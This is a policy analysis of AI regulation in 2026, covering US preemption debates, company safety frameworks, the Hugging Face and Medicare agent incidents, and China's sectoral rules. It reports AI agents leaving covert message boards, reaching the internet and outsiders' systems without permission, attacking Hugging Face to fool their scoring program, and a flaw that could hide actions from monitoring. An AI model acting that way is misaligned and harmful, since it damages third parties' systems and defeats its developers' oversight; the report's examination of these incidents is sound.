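A federal floor, which states could exceed, gives companies less of what they wanted from preemption. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, wants one set of rules for all fifty states. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, and estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast points out that most of the savings are extra tax revenue from faster adoption, and that the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions. Schruers has a stronger complaint about conflicting duties. He says that some laws make websites verify users' ages while others restrict the personal information they could use to do it.

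*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a full House vote in December. Neither he nor the Republican leadership has endorsed Trahan's changes, and any bill this Congress has not passed by early January will lapse. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. To enact a bill, they will still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

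### Early law, existing law and new information

The first of three arguments for waiting is that an early law may be wrong and hard to repeal. In *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, Dickinson and Frazier (2025) argue that legislators are far more likely to act too soon than too late. Once a law applies, companies organise their business around it and some people's jobs come to depend on it. A mistake in a large market can also spread. California's fire-safety rule for furniture became in effect a national standard, and people only later understood the health harms of the flame retardants that manufacturers used to meet it.

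AI laws have been easier to undo than this argument implies. Colorado passed a broad AI act in 2024 and replaced it with a weaker one in May 2026. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI after fifteen months, and the EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems. But the Colorado and EU duties had not yet taken effect, so few companies had adapted to them, and a president can revoke an executive order alone. A statute that had been in force for ten years might be much harder to remove.

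The second argument for waiting is that existing law already covers many harms. If a chatbot makes a false and damaging claim about someone, Dickinson and Frazier say, a court can apply ordinary defamation law. If an autonomous machine injures someone, the court can ask whether the design was defective or the operator careless. Judges can adapt such standards case by case, and lawsuits bring out facts that no legislator could have predicted. Rinehart (2025) adds in *The Value of Waiting* that the federal government already has more than 500 regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI.

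Liability works less well for catastrophes. A company cannot pay for damage that exceeds everything it owns, and a lawsuit after an engineered pandemic could not help the people who had died. Courts also learn little from near misses, which cause no damage to sue over. Dickinson and Frazier accept that new, systemic risks may need narrow, temporary statutes.

The remaining argument is that waiting gives governments time to learn. Will Rinehart, an economist by training who works at the American Enterprise Institute, borrows the idea of a real option from finance. A firm that can wait until next year to decide whether to build a factory may learn in the meantime whether anybody wants the product, so the chance to decide later has value. Rinehart says that a government has the same kind of option over regulation and gives it up by acting now. He concludes that when technology pulls further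 ahead of law, the best response is often to wait.

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who has long argued for "permissionless innovation", goes further and sees the lag as useful in itself. In his 2018 essay in The Bridge, he called the pacing problem a great equaliser because it forces governments to rethink how they regulate. This is persuasive where an old rule mainly protects established firms, as when ride-hailing apps made cities reconsider taxi licences that had kept competitors out. The argument is less persuasive for frontier models, because there were hardly any old rules to rethink.

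Rinehart's argument fits poorly with the ten-year ban that the House proposed a few months later. An option is valuable because its holder can use it when the evidence changes, and the ban would have stopped states from using theirs until 2035. Congress could still have acted, which may satisfy Rinehart because he thinks the federal government should handle speculative risks. But Congress has still not passed a general law on AI safety.

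He also writes that for existential risks "detection is more important than prevention". On that view, legislators should start by requiring information, such as incident reports and published test results. Such requirements are the main duties in SB 53 and the other state frontier laws that the FRONTIER Act was meant to displace.

### An invented example

Suppose a legislature is considering a safety law for AI. If the risk is high, the law is worth +10 because it prevents serious harm. If the risk is low, the law is worth −6 because companies bear its costs for nothing. Legislators think the two cases are equally likely, so

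value of acting now = ½ × 10 + ½ × (−6) = 2

Legislators could instead wait a year to find out which case is true. They would then pass the law only if the risk was high, so they would never impose an unnecessary law. But if the risk was high, the public would have spent a year unprotected. The harm from that delay is d.

value of waiting = ½ × (10 − d) + ½ × 0 = 5 − d/2

Waiting is better if 5 − d/2 is more than 2, that is, if d is below 6. If d, the loss from a year's delay, is 2, for example, waiting is worth 4, twice as much as acting.

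The comparison changes if the legislature can pass the law now and repeal it after a year. Suppose an unnecessary law then causes a total loss of c, including the losses from the year of compliance and from the repeal.

value of acting with repeal = ½ × 10 + ½ × (−c) = 5 − c/2

Legislators should compare the harm from a year with an unnecessary law to the harm from a year without a necessary one. If the first is smaller, passing a law now is better than waiting.

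| Harm of delay (d) | Loss after repeal (c) | Act, no repeal | Wait | Act, repeal if unnecessary | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3 | Wait |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Act, with repeal |
| 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | Act, with repeal |

The numbers are invented, but they help explain why people who agree about the risk may disagree about a particular law. A duty to publish safety frameworks costs companies little and is easy to repeal, so c is small. A ban on training large models could make a developer lose years of work that repeal would not restore, so c could be large.

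The example favors waiting because it assumes that the legislature learns the truth within a year. If the legislature has only an even chance of learning it, and would otherwise still have to decide at the original odds, waiting is worth 3.5 − d/2, so it beats a permanent law only if d is below 3. A year without a catastrophe would be weak evidence that the risk is low, since even a high risk might produce one only once a decade, and developers hold most of the other evidence. A disclosure law could improve the legislature's chance of learning the truth, in which case acting would produce more information than waiting.

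### Sunset clauses in practice

Dickinson and Frazier recommend that any AI statute include a sunset clause, which ends the law on a set date unless legislators renew it. They also recommend a compulsory review and a "sunrise clause" that delays the law until the government can enforce it. They doubt that legislators will use these tools, because voters reward visible action more than careful revision.

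Under the June 2026 draft, both the ban on state laws and the federal audit and transparency duties would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Linking them gave each side a reason to negotiate, since companies would lose their protection from state laws when the public lost the federal safeguards. But if officials took a year to write the rules, Congress would have at most two years of experience with them when deciding whether to renew.

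Earlier sunsets have not always led to the careful review their supporters expect, and a useful law can lapse because of an unrelated dispute. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies share information about hacking threats without breaking competition law. Roll Call reports that political objections to the government's cybersecurity agency have helped delay a long-term renewal of the act.

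Preemption can also outlast its sunset date. In 1998 Congress imposed a three-year ban on state taxes on internet access, then extended it several times and made it permanent in 2016. A three-year freeze on state AI laws could likewise have lasted much longer than three years.

### AI as normal technology

The harm of delay also depends on how quickly people put AI to use. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that people take up AI much more slowly than its capabilities improve. They distinguish between inventing better models, developing useful products and getting people and organisations to adopt them, each of which happens at its own pace. Factories, for instance, took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked.

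Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are most dangerous. A hospital has to test a diagnostic tool, train its doctors and work out who is responsible for errors, however well the model does on a benchmark. They favour policies that make society more resilient, such as better defences, over drastic measures based on uncertain forecasts. If they are right, legislators can see many harms develop before they become widespread.

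Recent adoption figures give some support to the case for waiting. The share of American firms using AI, measured with the same Census Bureau question, rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok reported in August 2026. At that rate of half a percentage point a month, it would take almost five more years to reach 50%. Large companies are moving faster. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on their operating profit stayed at 37%.

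Slow adoption is a good reason to wait before writing rules for AI in medicine, hiring or schools. It has little bearing on cyberattacks, because an attacker doesn't need the victim to adopt anything. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any customer was involved. How soon harms of that kind arrive depends more on how fast the models improve than on how fast people adopt them.

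### How fast progress changes the calculation

People who want laws sooner usually reply that rapid progress makes each year of delay more harmful. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made this case against the ten-year ban in a New York Times article in June 2025. He thought AI could change the world fundamentally within two years, and he called a ten-year moratorium far too blunt. He argued that a moratorium without a federal plan would leave states unable to act and the country without a national policy. But he did not oppose preemption in principle, and he proposed a federal transparency standard that could later replace the state laws.

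Fiefia applies the same reasoning to a much shorter ban, the three-year clause in the June draft. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said at a conference on 1 December 2026 (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). In the three years before Claude Opus 4.6, the leading time horizon grew from minutes to about 12 hours. His objection applies more strongly to the July version of the FRONTIER Act, because its ban has no end date. He does accept that Congress should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

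In the example, faster progress raises d, because a more capable model can do more harm during the year without a law. That favours acting, but progress may also make a badly designed law out of date sooner, and so more harmful to keep. Waiting also becomes less useful to legislators, since lessons from one generation of models may barely apply to the next. Fast progress is therefore a stronger argument for rules that officials can revise quickly than for detailed statutes.

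The same reasoning weakens the case for banning state laws. If Congress is slow and nobody can predict the next danger, it helps if more than one legislature can respond. A ban is easier to defend if a federal regulator can revise the rules that replace state law. The FRONTIER Act would let a regulator revise the rules for safety frameworks, but not lower the compute threshold.

Some members of Congress want to slow AI development instead. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 to pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public from its risks, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). In the example, the pause would reduce d while the government prepared. It would also raise c, because the public would lose a year of AI's benefits if the risk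 turned out to be low.

At the December conference, Alan Butler of EPIC suggested that Congress find the strongest state protections and match them in federal law, leaving courts to deal only with direct conflicts between federal and state rules. Neither Butler nor Fiefia expected Congress to pass a comprehensive AI law within a year. Fiefia plans to reintroduce his bill in Utah in the coming session.

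## Company safety policies and the agent incidents of 2026

Until Congress acts, most of the detailed rules for frontier models in the United States are ones developers wrote for themselves. A company can change its own rules in days, without waiting for legislation. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic changed theirs under pressure, after their AI agents broke into other organisations' computers.

### How an if-then policy works

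A safety framework is a published policy that sets out which safeguards a developer says it will apply at each level of model capability. Most frameworks are made up of conditional promises. Holden Karnofsky gives an example in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024): if a model can walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the developer must make sure that consumers can't easily get that help from it.

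A promise of this kind works as follows.

1. The company defines a capability that would be dangerous.
2. It tests new models for that capability.
3. If a model has the capability, or the company cannot rule it out, the company applies the safeguards it chose in advance.
4. If those safeguards are not ready, it holds back the release, and sometimes the training too.

Under the policy, the company does not have to predict when a danger will arrive, and it pays for the strictest safeguards only if the danger arrives. It also sets the conditions for those safeguards before it has a finished product to sell, when it has less reason to make them lenient. But the policy does not trigger the safeguards if the tests miss the dangerous capability.

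### From High to Critical in seven months

OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. It covers dangers including cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and AI that improves itself, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The framework has two levels for cyberattacks.

| Level | What the model can do | When safeguards must be in place |
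|---|---|---|
| High | Develop working attacks on well-defended systems using unknown flaws, or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions | Before release |
| Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal | During development and before release |

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity on 5 February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The model's system card called the decision a precaution. Six months later, the company was testing Astra, which was still in development. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said staff had concluded the night before that they could not rule out the Critical level for Astra.

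On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical definition. In tests led by experts, the model had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. It had also scored 100% on a public benchmark. Because some of the answers might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a replacement benchmark from 20 flaws made public more recently.

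OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, four weeks after it first suspected that the model might be Critical. It restricted the strongest cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers and added software that stops a task if the model seems to exceed its permissions. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned this software might also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

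OpenAI's own tests suggest that Astra was safer than its predecessor in some respects. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in twelve still got past the model, so OpenAI also relies on separate filters and on reviewing suspicious accounts. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to compromise surrounding systems in 56% of tests, while Astra did so in none.

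OpenAI wrote the definitions, ran most of these tests, designed the safeguards and decided that they were good enough. Words such as "many" and "hardened" leave a lot to its judgement. In August it was cautious and acted before it had proof, but another company could have read the same definition and waited for more evidence.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It defined AI Safety Levels, modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and set security and release requirements for each. If the company's models advanced faster than its ability to meet the requirements, it would have to pause training until it caught up. The policy allowed an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly.

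Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, was a complete rewrite.

| | First version, 2023 | Version 3.0, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main method | Safety levels with required safeguards | Published safety roadmaps and risk reports |
| If safeguards are not ready | Pause | No pause if Anthropic lacks a significant lead over a competitor |

Anthropic's main reason for the change was competition. It argued that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace and the world may be no safer. Semafor reported the change under the headline *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), and Transformer titled its article *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026).

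The argument is reasonable for a single company, since a pause that only sends customers to a rival with worse safeguards protects nobody. But the new rule removes the promise to pause in a close race, when companies are most tempted to cut corners. If two equally advanced developers both adopted the new rule, neither would have a significant lead, so neither would have to pause even if both thought their models were dangerous.

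OpenAI's framework has had a similar clause since April 2025. It allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to acknowledge any such change publicly and to keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

Companies can tighten a policy just as quickly. By 26 August, five weeks after disclosing its role in the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI required monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. No outsider had to approve either that change or Anthropic's. State laws in California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish their frameworks but mostly let developers rewrite them.

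### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in a test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that a research model the company never intended to release was mainly responsible. OpenAI wanted to find out what its models could do, so it ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have.

The first signs came two months earlier, on 12 May, when an agent in training left a note for other agents on an internal OpenAI system, which became an improvised message board. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using such a board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 4 July, the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI's security staff opened an incident the next day, repaired the system and allowed the tests to resume, but the leaders in charge did not know about the message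 board.

The agents soon built another board, and on 11 July they broke into Hugging Face. On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it and that it had gone to the police, but it did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. An alert led OpenAI to investigate on 19 July. The next day its staff linked the company's own agents to the attack, and OpenAI disclosed the link publicly on 21 July.

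OpenAI took nine days to identify its agents as the attackers, and by then nearly eight weeks had passed since its staff first saw warning signs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some of these signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI said that some should have led to an earlier response. People at the company had noticed part of the problem, but the information did not reach those who could have stopped the tests.

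OpenAI was already using monitoring software for much of its training and internal coding work, but not for these tests. When its staff later ran the current version on records of the incident, they found that it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

The incident exposes a weakness in if-then policies. A company needs to test a model to learn whether it is dangerous, and it may have to remove some safeguards to get an accurate result. If safeguards depend on that result, the model can do harm before they apply. It is safer to assume the worst plausible result and protect the test accordingly, which is roughly what OpenAI now says it does. When its monitoring software raises one of the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

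### An investigation on the company's terms

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, to examine the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

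Many of the agents had tasks that turned out to be impossible, so they looked for ways to fool the program that scored them. The researchers concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. The agents were trying to get around a check they wrongly believed the program made, so the attack could not improve their results.

The researchers spent six days at OpenAI. The company had planned a two-day visit, then invited them back twice to answer their questions and give them more complete records. It did not pay them, but it provided free computing. They relied on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyse more than a thousand very long records.

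OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, which excluded the warnings in May, the company's own investigation and its planned repairs. A regulator would want to know why a warning in May did not stop the tests in July, but the public has only OpenAI's account of that.

The company could also remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a description of the investigation's scope and terms. Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. In a footnote they admit that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their findings. Official aviation accident investigators do not have this worry, because they can demand evidence from an unwilling airline.

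METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. The Decoder reports that investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data. METR also suggested shorter initial investigations to establish the basic facts sooner.

### The Medicare breach

In the same summer, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament. The internal agent lacked the usual safeguards and had been assigned to research medical spending. On 19 June, Australian time, it got into the portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent saw patients'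 records.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after searching through billions of past agent runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September. The email went to an address for tips from the public, and nobody noticed it until the next afternoon. Staff confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the main cybersecurity officials heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the government had made the breach public by 24 September and that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's response.

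| Stage | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Breach began | 11 July | 19 June |
| OpenAI identified its agents | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI told the victim | By 21 July | 10 September |
| Public disclosure | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | By 24 September |
| Changes to safeguards | Stricter monitoring at OpenAI by 26 August | Services Australia began repairs by 14 September |

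Hugging Face caught the intruders itself and told the public, which left OpenAI little choice about whether to disclose. Services Australia did not notice its breach and learned of it 83 days after it happened, at least 29 days after OpenAI had recorded it. The flaw stayed open during those weeks, so a criminal who found it could have used it too.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had wanted to learn more before contacting the people affected. He said the response "was not good enough" and that it would have been better to share partial information early, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Kwon also agreed that the agency might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email.

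OpenAI's internal categories may explain some of the inconsistency. It treated the Hugging Face attack as an ordinary security incident and disclosed it a day after making the connection. But when its agents took over a German wiki to exchange messages, the company saw this as another example of misalignment (behaviour that developers did not intend), which it had already described in its research. OpenAI admitted, according to SiliconANGLE, that neither it nor the industry has a standard for reporting misalignment. The distinction makes little difference to the wiki's owner, so a reporting rule would work better if it depended on whether an incident affected an outsider's system, whatever the company called the cause.

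Reporting rules differ between the US and the EU. Fortune (2026) wrote in September that no US law required OpenAI to disclose such incidents. The EU gives providers of the most capable models 15 days to report a serious incident to the AI Office, and two days for the most serious ones. The European Commission confirmed that it had received OpenAI's report on the wiki but would not say when.

The problem affected more than one company. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April. Irregular, a firm that tests models for several developers, found another case involving an OpenAI model, and OpenAI says Irregular also told it about related incidents with other companies' models. Irregular suspended the tests. By October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity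 by its agents.

### Pauses and a shelved release

Anthropic paused some of its work six months after dropping its promise to do so, and OpenAI stopped some of its training twice.

| Company | What it paused | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Some training of its latest models, after the Hugging Face attack | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests and some riskier training | Several weeks |
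| OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use with its most capable models, with some exceptions | From September to 1 October |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributed the first slowdown to the attack and to early evidence that Astra might be Critical. The September pause came after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of their test environments, and fixed the flaws the agents found.

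These pauses show that a company can stop dangerous work within days, far sooner than a legislature could order it to, but not that it would accept a long pause. If the leading time horizon doubles every four months, a rival that keeps working would lengthen its horizon by about 8% during a two-week pause and multiply it by 2.8 during a six-month one. The first version of Anthropic's policy would have required a pause to last as long as the safeguards needed, but no company has yet had to decide in public whether to accept such a pause.

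Each company also decided for itself when to resume. OpenAI restarted training on 1 October but told the public only on 23 October, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. METR and Redwood said on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had since repaired the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not checked the repairs.

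The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence that voluntary policies can restrain a company. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October. On 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had shelved the model because, in internal tests, it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. No law required the cancellation, and it came before the model had harmed any customer.

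The decision also weakens OpenAI's reassurance about the original Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model and said it was far better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its permissions. Less than a month later, a newer version failed in that same respect. A good result for one version is therefore little evidence about the next, and a company has to repeat the tests for each version. Epoch AI has since tested GPT-6.2 Astra, so OpenAI held back one version without stopping the series.

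### Amodei's proposal and the White House accord

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. ANI's report on the essay lists three steps:

- outside evaluators who work inside AI companies
- coordination between companies on the pace of progress
- cooperation between governments.

Anthropic committed to the first. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and said OpenAI would match that commitment. Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Mark Zuckerberg disagreed. According to ETV Bharat, he implied the industry did not need to slow down together and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns.

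Amodei's proposal fits with the policy that Anthropic adopted in February, since both are based on the assumption that one company achieves little by slowing down alone. Anthropic concluded in February that it should not promise to slow down alone, and Amodei asked in September for an arrangement that would slow everyone. But companies made firm commitments only on evaluators, and those commitments need not slow anyone down. Coordinating a slowdown is much harder, because rivals that agree to delay their products may break competition law, and any of them could gain by quietly ignoring the agreement.

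Evaluators inside a company can learn far more than outsiders, but the public may not see what they learn. Anthropic, for example, removed much of the best evidence from METR's November findings.

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but nobody can enforce it in court. Gizmodo reported on 4 October that Trump had chosen Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force".

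The accord could make companies better at handling warnings. If an OpenAI board committee had received every report of unauthorised internet access, somebody might have connected the May observations with the July outage. An external auditor could also check whether a company follows its own framework. But controls, auditors and committees govern how a company makes decisions. They don't limit the capabilities it may develop, and the accord doesn't penalise a company for ignoring its auditor.

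### The case for rules that nobody can enforce

Supporters of non-binding rules can point to their speed. OpenAI went from its first suspicion about Astra to a restricted release in four weeks, while the European Commission has to allow at least three months for objections to a delegated act after drafting it. A company can also correct a mistake as soon as it sees one. If OpenAI's new monitoring stops too much legitimate work, the company can adjust it the same day.

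Companies also know more than regulators. OpenAI's staff could test Astra months before outsiders had access, replace an unreliable benchmark and search billions of records for past misconduct. In the week before the Australian hearing, the company said it was spending more than $500,000 a day on the search, according to Information Age. Few regulators could afford such a search, and none could have done it without OpenAI's data.

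OpenAI found the Medicare breach because it searched for its own failures. Binding rules might discourage such searches if every discovery led to a fine. American aviation regulators partly address this problem by waiving some penalties for pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations. A law on AI incidents could treat prompt reports leniently and punish late ones.

Opponents can point to the same events. OpenAI had a framework, monitoring software and early warnings, but the attack still happened, and no authority was responsible for asking about the warnings at the time. Services Australia waited weeks for information because OpenAI could choose when to share it. In February, Anthropic showed that a company may withdraw its most important promise when keeping it becomes a burden.

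Publicity gives voluntary rules some force. Journalists can compare a company's conduct with its policy, and American consumer protection law can apply to a company that deceives its customers about safety. But publicity works only on failures that outsiders hear about. Soon after the Hugging Face attack, Representative Greg Casar demanded mandatory independent testing and disclosure of security incidents, according to The National (2026).

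The arguments about speed and expertise mainly support letting companies design their own safeguards, and are much weaker reasons to let them decide whether to notify a victim. Services Australia needed to know about the flaw in its portal to repair it, but it didn't need expertise in AI.

### Putting the trigger into law

Legislators could combine the two approaches by writing if-then rules into statute. Bengio, Hinton and other researchers proposed this in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024). The rules would take effect automatically when AI reaches certain milestones, so they would tighten if progress was fast and relax if it was slow.

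A trigger lets the legislature debate a rule, the slowest part of lawmaking, while the dangerous capability is still hypothetical. Once a test finds the capability, the duty starts without another vote. A trigger also offers sceptics of early regulation a benefit, because companies bear few costs if the capability never appears.

A trigger's value depends on how accurate its test is. In the earlier example, the invented legislature faced even odds that a law would be worth +10 or −6, and a year without a necessary law did harm d. In this version, the law applies only if a test detects the danger. The test detects a high risk with probability q. If it misses one, the legislature learns the truth after a year and acts then. If the risk is low, the test gives a false alarm with probability f, which triggers an unnecessary law.

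value of a trigger = 5 − (1 − q) × d/2 − 3f

Waiting a year is worth 5 − d/2, so the trigger is better if q × d is more than 6 × f.

| Harm of delay (d) | Detection (q) | False alarms (f) | Trigger | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 20% | 4.2 | 4 |
| 2 | 80% | 40% | 3.6 | 4 |
| 6 | 80% | 40% | 3.2 | 2 |

If the test is unreliable, the trigger can be worse than waiting, unless delay is very harmful. Tests also become too easy for newer models, as Astra's perfect score on the public benchmark shows, so an agency would need the power to replace them.

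If Congress had copied OpenAI's definition of High into a statute in 2025, along with a duty to apply safeguards before release, the law would have covered GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. It would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the main model involved was never meant for release. To prevent that attack, the duty would also have had to apply to internal tests, and to start as soon as the company could not rule out the capability.

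Legislators would also have to decide who declares that a model has reached the trigger. If the developer decides, it can interpret "well-defended" in its own favour or test less thoroughly. An agency would be more independent but would need access to unreleased models. A compromise could let the developer decide first but require it to send its evidence to the agency, which could overrule the decision.

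Under a simpler rule, a developer whose agent enters an outsider's system without permission would have to tell the system's owner and the government within a fixed number of days. This rule would stay current as models change because it depends on what an agent has done rather than on a test of capability. It would also have covered the Medicare breach, though only from the day OpenAI found it. Australia is considering compulsory reporting of cybersecurity incidents that involve AI, which OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome. The government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

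## China's series of narrow rules

China has no general AI statute. Its regulators write a separate set of binding rules for each kind of AI service. The main sets have each taken between four months and a year to take effect after the draft was published. The most active regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which oversees the internet and is also an office of the Communist Party. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls China's regime the only one to have legislated for each generation of the technology as it arrived.

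Even so, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote in September 2026 that AI was outpacing existing laws and making regulation harder, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026).

### Five rules in five years

| Subject | Draft | Published | In force | Draft to application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | August 2021 | January 2022 | 1 March 2022 | 6 months |
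| Synthetic media | January 2022 | December 2022 | 10 January 2023 | 11 months |
| Generative AI services | 11 April 2023 | July 2023 | 15 August 2023 | 4 months |
| Labels on AI-generated content | September 2024 | March 2025 | 1 September 2025 | 12 months |
| Human-like interaction | 27 December 2025 | 10 April 2026 | 15 July 2026 | 7 months |

The earliest of these rules cover software that chooses what people see in an app, and altered faces and voices. The labelling rules require a visible mark and a hidden one in the file's metadata. The newest rules cover services that imitate a human personality and keep up an emotional relationship with the user (Jiang, 2026, *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*). They exempt ordinary customer service and question-and-answer tools, according to Just Security.

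The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and four other departments took less than seven months to regulate purely social AI companions, whereas the EU would need a new law to make them high-risk.

But companion chatbots had been on the market for years before the CAC published its draft. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, observes that China's earlier rules gave only limited guidance on these chatbots and on AI agents. Chinese regulators decide quickly once they choose a subject, but they can take a long time to choose it. A narrow rule also covers less than a broad one, so the next new product is more likely to need its own rule.

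### From ChatGPT to the generative AI measures

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The CAC published draft measures on generative AI a little over four months later and took comments until 10 May 2023, according to Sun and Zeng in *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*. The final text, dated 10 July, followed three months after the draft and applied from 15 August, eight and a half months after ChatGPT's release. The comparable part of the EU's AI Act took 63 months.

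The agencies revised the rules heavily in the three months between the two texts. The comparison below uses the translations in DigiChina's *Translation* (2023) and AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Covered | Exempt unless the developer serves the mainland public |
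| Accuracy of output | Must be "true and accurate" | Providers take effective measures to increase accuracy |
| Training data | Providers ensure that it is accurate and diverse | Providers take effective measures to improve it |
| Security assessment and filing | Before any public service | Only for services that can sway opinion or mobilise people |
| Users' identity | Users give their real names | No such clause |
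| Profiling of users | Banned | No ban, but no collection of unnecessary personal data |
| Overreliance and addiction | Protection for all users | Protection for minors |
| Forbidden output | Retrain the model within three months | Act promptly, correct the model and report to the authorities |
| Fines set by the measures themselves | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None |

The draft's accuracy requirement most needed changing. A language model produces likely text, and nobody can guarantee that it is true, so a strict reading would have made every chatbot illegal. Regulators who knew the technology better might not have written the clause, but China's regulators removed it before it took effect.

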